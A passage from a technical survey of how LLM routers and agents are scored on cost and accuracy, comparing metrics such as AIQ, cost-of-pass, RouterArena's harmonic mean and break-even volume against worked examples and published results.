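|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.517 | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Following RouteLLM's approach | 0.728 | 0.635 | 0.695 |
| Best IPR router | 0.821 | 0.685 | 0.766 |
| Ideal router with the true quality scores | 0.915 | 0.868 | 0.905 |

The printed formula gives random routing a score of 0.5 only if the cheapest model costs almost nothing. If budgets too small for the cheapest model count as no gain, the twelvefold price difference the paper mentions within the Claude family is enough to reduce that score to about 0.46, so the calculation presumably starts at the cheapest model's cost. The score is also not bounded by 1, because a router can outperform every individual model, as the ideal router does on MMLU.

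With a fixed set of models, Q_min and Q_max are constants, so Bounded-ARQGC ranks routers in the same order as their average quality over the same budgets. The budget range ends at the cost of the most expensive model. If A and B's six settings were the available models, the range would end at 10 cents and A would score higher. Adding a 30-cent model that neither system uses would put B ahead.

### Systems whose costs do not overlap

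*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), later a chapter of Zellinger's thesis, objects that comparing areas means little when every possible budget for one system is higher than every possible budget for the other. Suppose System D has two settings, (10, 0.92) and (20, 0.95), so its cheapest setting costs more than A's most expensive one. Over its own range, A averages 0.737 and D averages 0.935. D's average is higher, but it applies to users with at least 10 cents to spend per query, while A's applies to users with at most 4 cents, so comparing the two averages would ignore cost.

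Some published scores average over each curve's own cost range. *RouteJudge* (2026) divides the area by the difference in cost between the curve's cheapest and most expensive points. Under this rule, A could raise its score from 0.737 to 0.779 by adding a useless setting that costs 10 cents and is still 80% accurate. Dropping its cheapest setting instead would raise the score to 0.770.

AIQ's extension step addresses the objection by putting both systems on the same cost range. From 1 to 20 cents, A scores 0.790 and D scores 0.732. D reaches budgets below 10 cents by mixing with the null router, so at 1 cent it answers one query in ten, for an accuracy of 9.2%. This describes D fairly for a buyer who can leave queries unanswered and considers a missing answer as bad as a wrong one. Extending A to higher budgets needs no such condition, because a buyer with more money than A can use still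 gets A's 80% accuracy.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) instead extends the low-cost end of every router's curve to the cheapest point in the whole comparison. Here that point is A's (1, 0.60), so D's curve runs from there to (10, 0.92) and its score is 0.852. D now beats A on the same data and range.

| Rule at the low end | System A | System D |
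|---|---|---|
| Each system's own range | 0.737 | 0.935 |
| Mix with the null router, 1 to 20 cents | 0.790 | 0.732 |
| Start from the cheapest point in the comparison, 1 to 20 cents | 0.790 | 0.852 |

Chen and colleagues' rule is reasonable for routers that share a set of models, because any such router could send every query to the cheapest model. When the systems are unrelated, the rule credits D with one of A's settings.

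The reply is therefore right that the extended areas are meaningful averages. But most of the comparison between A and D then depends on the extensions, because there is no budget that both systems can spend in full by mixing their own settings. An evaluator could instead report that A is the only choice below 10 cents unless some queries can go unanswered, in which case D needs about 8.7 cents to match A's top accuracy and is more accurate at higher budgets.

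*LLM Router* (2026) sets the cost range in advance, from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most expensive, and extends the curve horizontally beyond the router's most expensive setting. Adding a rival router therefore can't change the range, though adding a model to the pool still can.

### AIQ in recent comparisons

Pulishetty, Ghantasala and colleagues (2025), in *One Head, Many Models*, built a router that predicts both the quality and the cost of each model's answer. On sets of five models from RouterBench, they report average AIQ gains of 23.85% over a nearest-neighbour router, 27.33% over a support vector machine and 3.34% over a small neural network. They write the cost range as a to b but don't say how to choose a and b.

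The new router's large gains come mainly from comparisons with weak baselines. In the second set of models, it scores 0.6659, the neural network 0.6656 and the nearest-neighbour router 0.493. The nearest-neighbour router's accuracy never exceeds 52.6%. The set includes Yi 34B, which scored above 55% on six of the seven datasets for which *RouterBench* lists results, so always using Yi would almost certainly have been better than using the nearest-neighbour router. It would probably also have beaten the new router's best accuracy of 67.7%, because Yi scored at least 74% on five of the seven. The mixing baseline would have shown this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

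Chen and colleagues compared six routers in August 2026 and stated their endpoint rules in full. In their own router, each model's provider bids with a predicted chance of success and a cost. The router picks the bid that maximises value × chance − cost, which is again a weighted sum. This router had the highest AIQ on all six datasets, but the comparison also has no mixing baseline.

The costs and accuracies of the single models in *RouterBench* are enough to estimate an AIQ. The second column of the table lists the AIQ of the hull of these points, calculated from the cheapest model's cost to GPT-4's.

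| Dataset | Mixing baseline (estimated) | RouteLLM | EmbedLLM | Auction router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| HellaSwag | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| GSM8K | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| Winogrande | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.794 |
| MBPP | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.775 | 0.805 |

On these figures, the auction router is 2.8 points ahead of blind mixing on GSM8K and 14 points ahead on MBPP. It is within a point on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and Winogrande, and 2.3 points behind on HellaSwag, where Yi alone gets 93.1%. The blind-mixing estimate uses all the questions, but the routers were scored on a 30% test split. Differences of a point or so therefore mean little, and the split could account for part of the MBPP gap. The cost ranges may also differ. A higher top cost would only raise the blind-mixing score,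 because once blind mixing reaches its maximum accuracy, it stays there as cost rises.

The cascades did worst in the comparison. One scored 0.545 on MMLU, below the 0.562 that sending every question to Mistral 7B would have scored. A score that low reflects a poor judge, or the way the curve starts, more than the worth of cascades in general.

Many commercial routers can't be compared by area. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a November review, found too few published cost–quality pairs to trace a frontier for any of the systems it covers. The systems' reported savings depend on the mix of queries, the price gap between the models and the quality that the evaluators held fixed.

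### Router skill and model strength

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, criticise AIQ, APGR and similar scores on two grounds. An average over the whole curve can hide a router's poor performance at low budgets. It also reflects both the router's skill and the large model's strength, so a poor router with an excellent large model can get a high score.

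They measure skill separately, as the ROC area for predicting which queries the small model will get wrong. For the first problem, they average accuracy over separate bands of the curve, such as the low-cost band, where only a small share of calls goes to the large model. The two measures were only loosely linked in their results. On a set of general instructions, their own router had a ROC area of 0.720, while a method that asks the model about its own ability had 0.490, which is no better than chance. Their average performance in the low-cost band was nearly the same, at 76.50 and 76.52. On MMLU, the ROC areas were 0.679 and 0.538, and the band averages were 78.5 and 77.5.

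The criticism matters more to someone designing routers than to someone buying one, because a buyer gets the models along with the router and cares about their combined accuracy. A designer can remove most of the large model's influence by subtracting the AIQ of the mixing baseline, which uses the same models. Unlike the AIQ, the ROC area doesn't account for whether the large model would do any better. A router that sends the large model only queries that both models get wrong could have a perfect ROC area for those queries and still gain no accuracy from the money spent on them. The same problem limited Bouchard's longer cascades.

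## Composite scores and cost per correct answer

The area under a curve summarises the whole curve, but many comparisons have only one operating point per system. Researchers then often combine each system's cost and accuracy in a fixed formula, such as a ratio or a harmonic mean. These formulas do not include an explicit price of error, but each implies one that can be derived algebraically.

### Cost divided by accuracy

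Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure what a right answer costs. For one model and one problem,

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt is right

A model that solves a problem one time in four needs four attempts on average, so a right answer costs on average four times as much as an attempt. This average cost of a right answer is called the cost-of-pass, and it is infinite if the model never solves the problem.

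Dividing average cost by average accuracy gives these figures for A and B, in cents per right answer:

| | Cheapest setting | Middle setting | Most expensive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.67 | 2.70 | 5.00 |
| System B | 2.00 | 6.45 | 10.87 |

A wins on its cheapest setting alone, at 1.67 cents per correct answer against 2.00 for B. The other settings don't affect the result. Even if B's 10-cent setting were always right, it would cost 10 cents per correct answer.

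Choosing the lowest ratio is the same as using a weighted sum at one particular price. Let r be the lowest ratio among all the settings. Every setting then has cost / accuracy ≥ r, which rearranges to

r × accuracy − cost ≤ 0

The left side is the weighted sum with the price of error set to r. It is zero for the setting with the lowest ratio and negative for any setting with a higher one, so the lowest-ratio setting is also the best choice at v = r. Here r is 1.67 cents, a price at which A's cheapest setting only breaks even. A user who values a right answer at a dollar gets a net 59 cents of value per query from that setting and 82 cents from B's best.

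*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* notes that cost per correct answer resembles its dollar-based reward with one constant price of error for every use. That price is the same for every user, but it depends on which systems are compared. If a third system answered 30% of queries correctly at 0.1 cents per query, it would have the lowest cost per correct answer, and the implied price would fall to 0.33 cents.

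The ratio does suit someone who has a fixed budget and more queries than it covers, when wrong answers do no harm. With $10, A's cheapest setting answers 600 of 1,000 queries correctly, and B's most expensive setting answers 92 of 100.

### Adding a human expert

To avoid infinite costs, Erol and colleagues add a human expert who is always right. They estimate the expert's fee from the time a problem takes and a typical hourly rate. An AIME problem, for example, takes 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, or $20. For each problem they take the cheaper of the model and the expert, then average over the problems. They ran ten models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, eight times on up to 128 problems from each of six benchmarks.

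| Benchmark | Expert's fee | Best single model | Average cost with that model and the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00005 |
| BBQ (social bias) | $0.10 | GPT-4o | $0.006 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | o3-mini | $0.11 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | o3-mini | $2.03 |
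| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $58 | o1 | $8.07 |

Small models were the best value on the easiest task and reasoning models on the hardest. As new models came out, the lowest available cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. (The fitted curve falls towards a floor, so these times describe the part of the cost above the floor.)

The expert's fee accounts for most of the cost on the hard benchmarks. An o3-mini attempt at an AIME problem cost about 2 cents, but the model's average cost across the benchmark is $2.03. That average fits a model that never solved three of the 30 problems, since three $20 fees spread over 30 problems come to $2.00. The fee therefore acts as a price of error, charged when the model fails a problem eight times. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages instead, which cut the AIME fee to $4.55, o1 fell from second to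 fourth place on that benchmark.

The expert also changes the comparison of A and B. Suppose each setting always solves some queries and never solves the rest, and the expert charges a dollar. The average cost is then accuracy × cost + (1 − accuracy) × 100 cents, which is 23.2 cents for A's best setting and 17.2 for B's, so B is cheaper. They tie when the expert charges 50 cents. This formula leaves out the cost of attempts at queries the model can't solve, so it assumes the user knows in advance which ones to send to the expert.

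Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a model answers three or four times and returns the most common answer, and found that it didn't lower the cost-of-pass on any benchmark. This result reflects the metric more than the value of voting, because three votes cost three times as much and so lower the cost-of-pass only if they more than triple the chance of a right answer.

### Whether repeated attempts are independent

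*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* objects to the reasoning behind the ratio. A model with 60% accuracy has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt only if each attempt is at a new question. If it fails a question once, it may well keep failing when it retries that question.

The AIME results support this. o3-mini was right on 77% of its attempts. If it had that chance on every problem, the probability of failing a given problem eight times in a row would be less than one in 100,000, but it apparently did so on three out of 30. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 12.5% of its attempts. Under the same assumption, it should have failed all eight attempts on about ten problems, but its average cost implies that it did so on 23.

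But the formula in *Cost-of-Pass* applies to one problem at a time. It uses the chance of success on that problem, and attempts that differ only in the model's random sampling are independent given the problem. So the objection is right about a ratio of averages, like the one for A and B above, but not about the per-problem version. In practice, though, eight attempts aren't enough to distinguish a very hard problem from an impossible one. If o3-mini solves a problem one time in twenty, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts. The calculation would then put the cost of that problem at $20, although twenty attempts cost about 40 cents.

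A bigger weakness is that cost-of-pass assumes answers can be checked for free. Erol and colleagues point out that someone who guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so they can keep guessing until they are right and never need the expert. When they had Llama 3.1 8B guess on GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for o1. They suggest excluding guessers, requiring several right answers in a row, or charging for failed attempts.

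The most direct remedy is to include the cost of checking each answer. If a check costs k, the ratio becomes (cost + k) / accuracy. At k = 36 cents, the best settings of A and B both cost 50 cents per right answer. If checking costs more than that, B costs less per right answer. At the wage Sun and colleagues used for waiting time, 36 cents pays for 39 seconds of work.

### The harmonic mean of accuracy and cost

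*RouterArena*, which tested 12 routers on 8,400 queries, ranks them by a weighted harmonic mean. It converts cost to a score between 0 and 1:

cost score = (log₂ c_max − log₂ cost) / (log₂ c_max − log₂ c_min)

Costs are in dollars per thousand queries. The lower limit, c_min, is $0.0044, the cost of always using the cheapest model, and c_max is $200, the cost of OpenAI's o1-pro. Each doubling of cost lowers the cost score by 0.065. The overall score is

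score = (1 + β) × accuracy × cost score / (β × accuracy + cost score)

where β is the weight of cost relative to accuracy, 0.1 by default. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a router that costs $200 per thousand queries scores zero even if it is always right.

With the default constants, A scores 0.605 at its 2-cent setting and B scores 0.483 at its middle setting, which no weighted sum selects. With β = 0.01, B scores higher, 0.813 to 0.767, and the two tie at β ≈ 0.019. The ranking also depends on the upper limit, c_max. If a model costing $2,000 per thousand queries came out and the leaderboard raised c_max to match, B would score higher at the default β, 0.723 to 0.695.

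The implied price of error comes from asking how much extra cost exactly cancels a small gain in accuracy. The score stays constant when 1/accuracy + β/(cost score) does, which gives

implied price = (10.7 / β) × cost × (cost score / accuracy)²

where 10.7 is the natural logarithm of c_max / c_min. Because the cost score is logarithmic, the price is proportional to what the user already spends, apart from the squared term. MIRT-BERT, a router that answers 66.9% of queries correctly for $0.15 per thousand, has an implied price of 1.6 cents per error. For GPT-5, which has a built-in router and gets 74.0% right for $14.02, it is 17 cents. The score thus treats the GPT-5 user as willing to pay ten times as much for the same improvement, simply because they already spend more. The growth doesn't continue for ever. At a given accuracy the implied price peaks at $27 per thousand queries and falls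 to zero at c_max, which is why B's 10-cent setting does so badly. Its implied price is only 5 cents.

### How routers rank

The choice of β changes the order a great deal. These are five of the 12 routers:

| Router | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Rank at β = 0.01 | Rank at β = 0.1 | Rank at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | $14.02 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Azure's router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
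| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GraphRouter | 57.0% | $0.34 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| RouterDC | 32.0% | $0.07 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

*RouterArena* suggests β = 1 for users with limited budgets. With that setting, GPT-5 ranks last, five places below a router that gets two out of three answers wrong.

A weighted sum makes the choice much easier to read. On the published costs and accuracies, MIRT-BERT is the best of the 12 if an error costs between about 0.02 and 3 cents, Azure's router is best from there to about 23 cents, and GPT-5 is best above that. A buyer can place themselves in one of these ranges, but it is hard to see how anyone would know their β. (One of the ranks is also doubtful. The scores use an accuracy of 62.2% for RouteLLM, but elsewhere *RouterArena* gives it 47.0% at a much lower cost. With those figures it would drop from ninth to eleventh at the default β.)

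*VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, also with β = 0.1, to score routers that choose among 17 models that can read images. The top three routers were RouterDC (retrained for this task), VLC and a small neural network, which scored 74.59, 74.33 and 74.23 out of 100. Those gaps are well within the variation between training runs. The strongest single model came eighth with 68.88. It answered 78.0% of the test questions correctly at $2.72 per 10,000 questions, while RouterDC answered 77.5% correctly at $1.04.

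The same β represents different preferences in the two benchmarks because their cost limits differ. Back-calculated from the published scores, the limits in *VL-RouterBench* seem to span a factor of about 80, compared with 45,000 in *RouterArena*, so doubling the cost lowers the cost score two and a half times as much in *VL-RouterBench*. Applying *RouterArena*'s limits to *VL-RouterBench*'s published operating points would put VLC first and lift the strongest single model from eighth to fourth.

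The score also influenced how Huang and colleagues built their routers. They compared ways of combining text and image information, and one, GMU, reached 81.8% accuracy at $3.32 per 10,000 questions. They chose another, with 74.6% at $0.55, because it had a higher score. GMU costs about 0.4 cents for each additional right answer, so it would be the better choice for almost anyone whose errors have real consequences.

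### Incremental benefit per cost

Cost-of-pass is the inverse of a slope, that of the line from a free system that is always wrong to the operating point. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *AutoMix*, measure the slope from a small model's point instead. Their system is a cascade that relies on the small model's repeated checks of its own answer. The incremental benefit per cost (IBC) of any such method is

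IBC = (method's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (method's cost − small model's cost)

Applying the same formula to the large model instead of the method gives a baseline, and the lift is the percentage by which the method's IBC exceeds this baseline. The baseline is the slope of the mixing line between the two models, so a positive lift means that the method beats mixing. The inverse of the method's IBC is the price of error at which a user is indifferent between the method and the small model.

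If each system's cheapest setting is its small model and its most expensive setting is its large model, the lift is 110% for A's middle setting and −14% for B's. Like the performance gap recovered in *RouteLLM*, the lift can't be used to compare systems built on different models, because raising all of B's accuracies by eight points would leave its lift unchanged.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested three small models, each paired with GPT-4 as the large model, on five datasets of questions about documents and conversations. They averaged the lift over five equal cost ranges. The main version of AutoMix had a positive lift in all 15 combinations of small model and dataset, from 8.5% to 156.8%. FrugalGPT, a cascade with a trained scorer, had a negative lift in four of them, even though they counted the cost of AutoMix's checks but not of FrugalGPT's scorer.

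Lift is a poor measure of the size of the benefit. Suppose GPT-4 costs 200 times as much as the small model and is 20 points more accurate, and each round of checking costs as much as an answer from the small model. A cascade that sends 1% of queries to GPT-4 and gains 0.6 points has a lift of 99%, but is only 0.3 points above random mixing. A cascade that sends half the queries to GPT-4 and gains 15 points has a lift of 48% and is almost 5 points above mixing. Small gains at costs close to the small model's produce the largest lifts. Averaging over cost ranges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

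### Charging a router for its training labels

All the scores so far count only the cost of answering queries. Many routers also need training labels, which show how well each model did on a set of past queries, and collecting them means paying every model to answer every query. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, count how many queries a router has to serve before it recovers that expense:

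break-even volume = cost of the labels / (cost per query of the best single model − cost per query of the router)

The router's cost is the lowest cost at which it matches the accuracy of the best single model. If the router can't match that accuracy, or saves nothing when it does, the break-even volume is infinite.

The SaveRouter paper compares 11 routers, including SaveRouter itself, which collects only 33% to 41% of the labels. For each query, SaveRouter tests a few models that look strong or that it has rarely tested on similar queries, and it estimates the labels for the others.

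| Benchmark | SaveRouter's break-even volume | Fastest router with all the labels | Routers that never break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 5,300 | 11,500 | 1 of 11 |
| MMR-Bench | 18,200 | 34,100 | 7 of 11 |
| RouterBench | 42,600 | 326,400 | 5 of 11 |
| MixInstruct | 1.23 million | 11.63 million | 6 of 11 |

Many of the routers never pay for themselves by this measure, so their serving costs alone can be misleading. SaveRouter's lead is less certain. The evaluation picks each router's cheapest adequate setting from its test results, and SaveRouter had more chances of a lucky result because it had more than 200 settings, while some rivals had 30 or 64.

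The router that breaks even first isn't always the best long-run choice. On LLMRouterBench, a version of SaveRouter that picks its labels at random broke even after 3,800 queries, compared with 5,300 for the standard version. But it then cost 30% as much per query as the best single model, while the standard version cost 23% as much. On these figures, the standard version is cheaper overall after roughly 22,000 queries. Using more labels can also delay break-even but lower the serving cost. On RouterBench, two labels per query gave the earliest break-even and eight gave the lowest serving cost.

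However, the accuracy target is rigid. On RouterBench, a router that peaked at 80.2% accuracy never broke even, while one that peaked at 80.5% broke even after 326,400 queries. A router also gets no credit for being more accurate than the best single model. If A's 4-cent setting is the single model and B is the router, B needs 7.43 cents per query to match A's 80%, so its break-even volume is infinite, however much its 92% accuracy is worth.

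A buyer with a price of error can avoid both problems by dividing the cost of the labels by the gain in utility instead of by the saving. At a price of $1, B is worth 6 cents more per query than A, so labels costing $600 would pay for themselves after 10,000 queries. At a price of 50 cents or less, the labels would never pay for themselves.

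## Leaderboards that report the frontier or a range of prices

An evaluator can also publish the cost and accuracy of every system without combining them in a formula, and let readers judge. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this for agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000. The site *Open Agent Leaderboard* also shows a frontier of accuracy against spending.

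### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots

Each benchmark has a plot of accuracy against the dollar cost of the whole run. The frontier is a convex hull, because a user can choose between two agents at random. Only supported points therefore count as on the frontier, and an agent below the hull is off it even if no other single agent dominates it.

The hull starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a user can always choose not to deploy an agent. Like *RouterBench*'s null router, this starting point can remove cheap systems from the frontier. Suppose a system costs half a cent per query and gets 20% right. It is cheaper than every setting of A and B, so none of them dominates it. But sending half the queries to A's 1-cent setting and leaving the rest unanswered also costs half a cent per query on average, and gets 30% right.

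Starting from zero also treats a failed task as no worse than an untried one. Kapoor and colleagues found failures in their own logs that were worse than not trying, such as agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. Such a failure scores zero on the benchmark, the same as declining the task.

The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, and GPT-5 and a low-effort o4-mini in four each. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million, was on the frontier in one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. These counts are a poor way to rank the models, because a hull that starts at zero always includes the agent with the lowest cost per right answer, however few tasks it solves.

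Spending more often did not improve accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171 with one harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 with another. Raising the reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The frontier also goes out of date. Opus 4.1 was on it for only one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and scored 51.1% there for $412. According to the website of Princeton University's *HAL*, the newer Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87 with a different scaffold, or 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The team has since paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the site's frontiers leave out the strongest current models.

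### Why cost belongs on the plot, and in which unit

The same group had argued for such plots a year earlier in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), pointing out that anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. AlphaCode, a programming system, solved close to 0% of problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that ignores cost therefore rewards spending, even if its readers care only about which ideas work.

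They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by running three published agents five times each and comparing them with simple baselines. One baseline called GPT-4 again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. This baseline's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

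*AI Agents That Matter* also explains when to measure cost in dollars. A researcher testing whether a new design is better has reason to avoid dollar costs, since prices change and large providers can undercut small ones. A buyer needs dollar costs, and substitutes can be misleading. Mistral, a French AI company, compared its models with rivals by the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each token. Mixtral 8x7B had about as many as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

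Cost also depends on whether a model gets a benchmark's questions together or one at a time. NovelQA gives a model all the questions about a novel at once, and a system that looks up relevant passages then costs half as much as a model that reads the whole book. If users asked the questions one at a time, the lookup system would cost less than a twentieth as much, because the other model would have to reread the book for every question.

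The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has separate plots for dollars and tokens. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier in only one. A token plot alone isn't much use to a buyer, because it counts a token from Opus 4.1 the same as one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which costs less than a hundredth as much. But token counts let readers recalculate the dollars when prices change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. The 2024 paper recommended publishing input and output token counts for this reason, and the group built a prototype web page where readers could enter their own provider's prices.

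### Results at several prices

An evaluator can report rankings at several prices of error, a compromise between a bare plot and a single score. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu et al., 2026) scored eleven routers by α × performance − β × cost, using five pairs of weights (α, β) from (1, 0), where only performance counts, to (0.2, 0.8). This score is the weighted sum with a price of error of α/β.

The rankings changed a great deal with the weight given to cost. On a mixture of 3,729 general questions, the router RouterDC ranked first when only quality counted and tenth of eleven at the heaviest cost weight. On questions about images and video, MLPRouter, a small neural network, ranked near the bottom when only quality counted but first at every cost weight from 0.4 upward.

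Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, seem to have found the opposite. On their own benchmark of nine models and 5,000 test questions, they scored 16 routing methods by (1 − λ) × accuracy − λ × cost, dividing each cost by that of the most expensive model on the same query. The top five methods were almost tied at each of four cost weights.

The scores shrink as λ rises, which makes the methods look closer to tied than they are. Dividing a gap in scores by 1 − λ converts it back into points of accuracy. The table shows the converted gap between the best and fifth-best methods, on their benchmark and on the *RouterBench* data.

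| Cost weight λ | Price of error, as a multiple of the most expensive model's cost per query | Gap on their own benchmark | Gap on RouterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.3 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

The near-tie holds in most of these cases but not on RouterBench at λ = 0.7, where two simple methods that choose a model based on similar past queries are far ahead of the rest. The weaker methods also fall well behind. On the paper's own benchmark at λ = 0.2, the last of the 16 methods trails the best by 10 points of accuracy.

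The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because ranks can change completely while the gaps in score stay small. This also happens in the data from Lu and colleagues. On RouterBench, their nearest-neighbour router ranks first when only quality counts, eleventh at λ = 0.2 and first again at λ = 0.7, but at λ = 0.2 it is only 2.3 points of accuracy behind the leader. RouterDC's lead in *LLMRouter* was also small, at 80.56 against 80.54 for the runner-up, a difference of less than one question.

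RouterDC is also not part of the near-tie. Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods for accuracy but compared costs only for the 16 with calibrated scores, which can be read as the probability of a correct answer. This let them subtract cost from every score in the same way after training. RouterDC learns to match queries with the models that answer them correctly, and subtracting a cost from its matching score has no clear meaning.

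Some of the difference is real, though. In *LLMRouter*, single-turn routers scored from 64% to 81% on the general questions when only quality counted, so they did not plateau at a similar score. Lu and colleagues tried up to 15 architectures for each method and picked the one that did best on separate validation questions. Such careful tuning tends to narrow the gaps between methods.

Two strong routers with nearly equal accuracy could choose different models on up to 70% of queries, but the queries that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two. A buyer whose queries resemble only part of the benchmark might therefore see a larger gap in accuracy.

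Both sweeps leave out most buyers for whom errors are expensive. With costs scaled as in *The Routing Plateau*, the highest finite price of error tested is four times the most expensive model's price for the query. If that model costs a cent per query, the four weights cover prices of error from 0.11 to 4 cents, and the next price is infinite. Someone for whom an error costs a dollar is much closer to the infinite-price column, where only quality counts. A sweep over prices in dollars, spaced multiplicatively, would be useful to more readers.

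*MMR-Bench* (Ma, Lai and Ye, 2026), a benchmark for routers that handle images, instead reports three numbers from each cost–accuracy curve: the average height over a shared cost range, the highest accuracy reached, and the cost of matching the best single model as a share of that model's cost. Over the range from 1 to 10 cents, System A wins on average height, as it did under AIQ, and System B wins on highest accuracy. If the six settings are the pool of single models, the best is B's 10-cent setting, which A never matches, so B wins on the third number too. Winning on two of the three numbers doesn't show that B is the better choice for a user with a small budget.

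### Estimated frontiers can be too high

The accuracies on a plot are estimates, and the frontier consists of the highest ones for their cost. Suppose ten agents cost the same and each has a true accuracy of 60%. On 50 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 71% on average, and the plot will show that agent as the frontier. On a rerun, it would probably score around 60%.

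Repeated runs would reduce the problem, but they are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to use single runs without error estimates for most of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. When they ran agents five times in their 2024 work, many published scores were higher than the best of their five runs. Bouchard, studying cascades, chose the settings on one half of the questions and scored them on the other half. This removes the selection bias at no extra cost, although each half is noisier.

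The bias is worst for the ideal router, usually called an oracle. Researchers usually estimate its accuracy by giving it credit whenever any model got the question right. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the oracle can do no better than 50% on it. But with one run of each model, at least one will almost certainly be right, so the estimate is close to 100%. With ten runs of each, the highest of the 21 observed success rates still averages 79%.

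Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *The Capability Frontier*. Most of them work at Martian, a company that builds routers. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. Their main method calculates the oracle's accuracy from different numbers of runs, fits a curve to its decline as the number of runs grows, and extrapolates to infinitely many runs. They checked the method on simulated data and against a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each model has an aptitude for each topic. The extrapolation is a weak point, since their simulations needed about 50 runs before the bias declined in a regular way.

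With ten runs, the correction lowered average accuracy over the benchmarks only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, though accuracy on BigCodeBench, a difficult programming test, fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. The correction changed cost more, raising the oracle's average from 5.4 to 8.3 cents per question, because the uncorrected oracle tended to choose models whose recorded runs happened to be cheap.

Lu and colleagues measured the bias on their own benchmark by relabelling each model as right or wrong according to the majority of ten answers. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Majority voting doesn't remove all of the bias, because it counts a model that is right six times in ten as always right. Still, the best router was more than 13 points below the oracle, so noise in single runs explains little of that gap.

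### Single runs can also understate what is reachable

A user who can combine models, or check answers and try again, may get much better results than from any single run. Fowler and colleagues found that the corrected oracle made 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark, and that it could match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

The 54% is an average of 16 percentages, some from benchmarks where the best model was already almost perfect. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is 36% fewer errors. No real router gets close to the oracle. The strongest ones Lu and colleagues tested were 11 to 29 points below it.

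*The Capability Frontier* claims in its title that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average reduction in errors when all 21 models answer every question ten times and a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing picks a right answer if there is one. One answer from each model was enough to reach 100% on GPQA Diamond, but its questions are multiple-choice and lucky guesses count in full, as they do in cost-of-pass.

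The 82% does not come from a comparison at matched cost, although the paper's summary presents it that way. The average cost per question rose from $0.17 to $9.34, and accuracy from 82.4% to 95.2%, so each error avoided cost about $72. Fowler and colleagues point out that asking one model at a time and stopping at the first right answer would be much cheaper. Programming tasks with good tests have something close to their judge, so a leaderboard that allows one attempt understates what a buyer can get. It may not understate this for medical questions, where checking the answer takes a doctor.

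### One number or none

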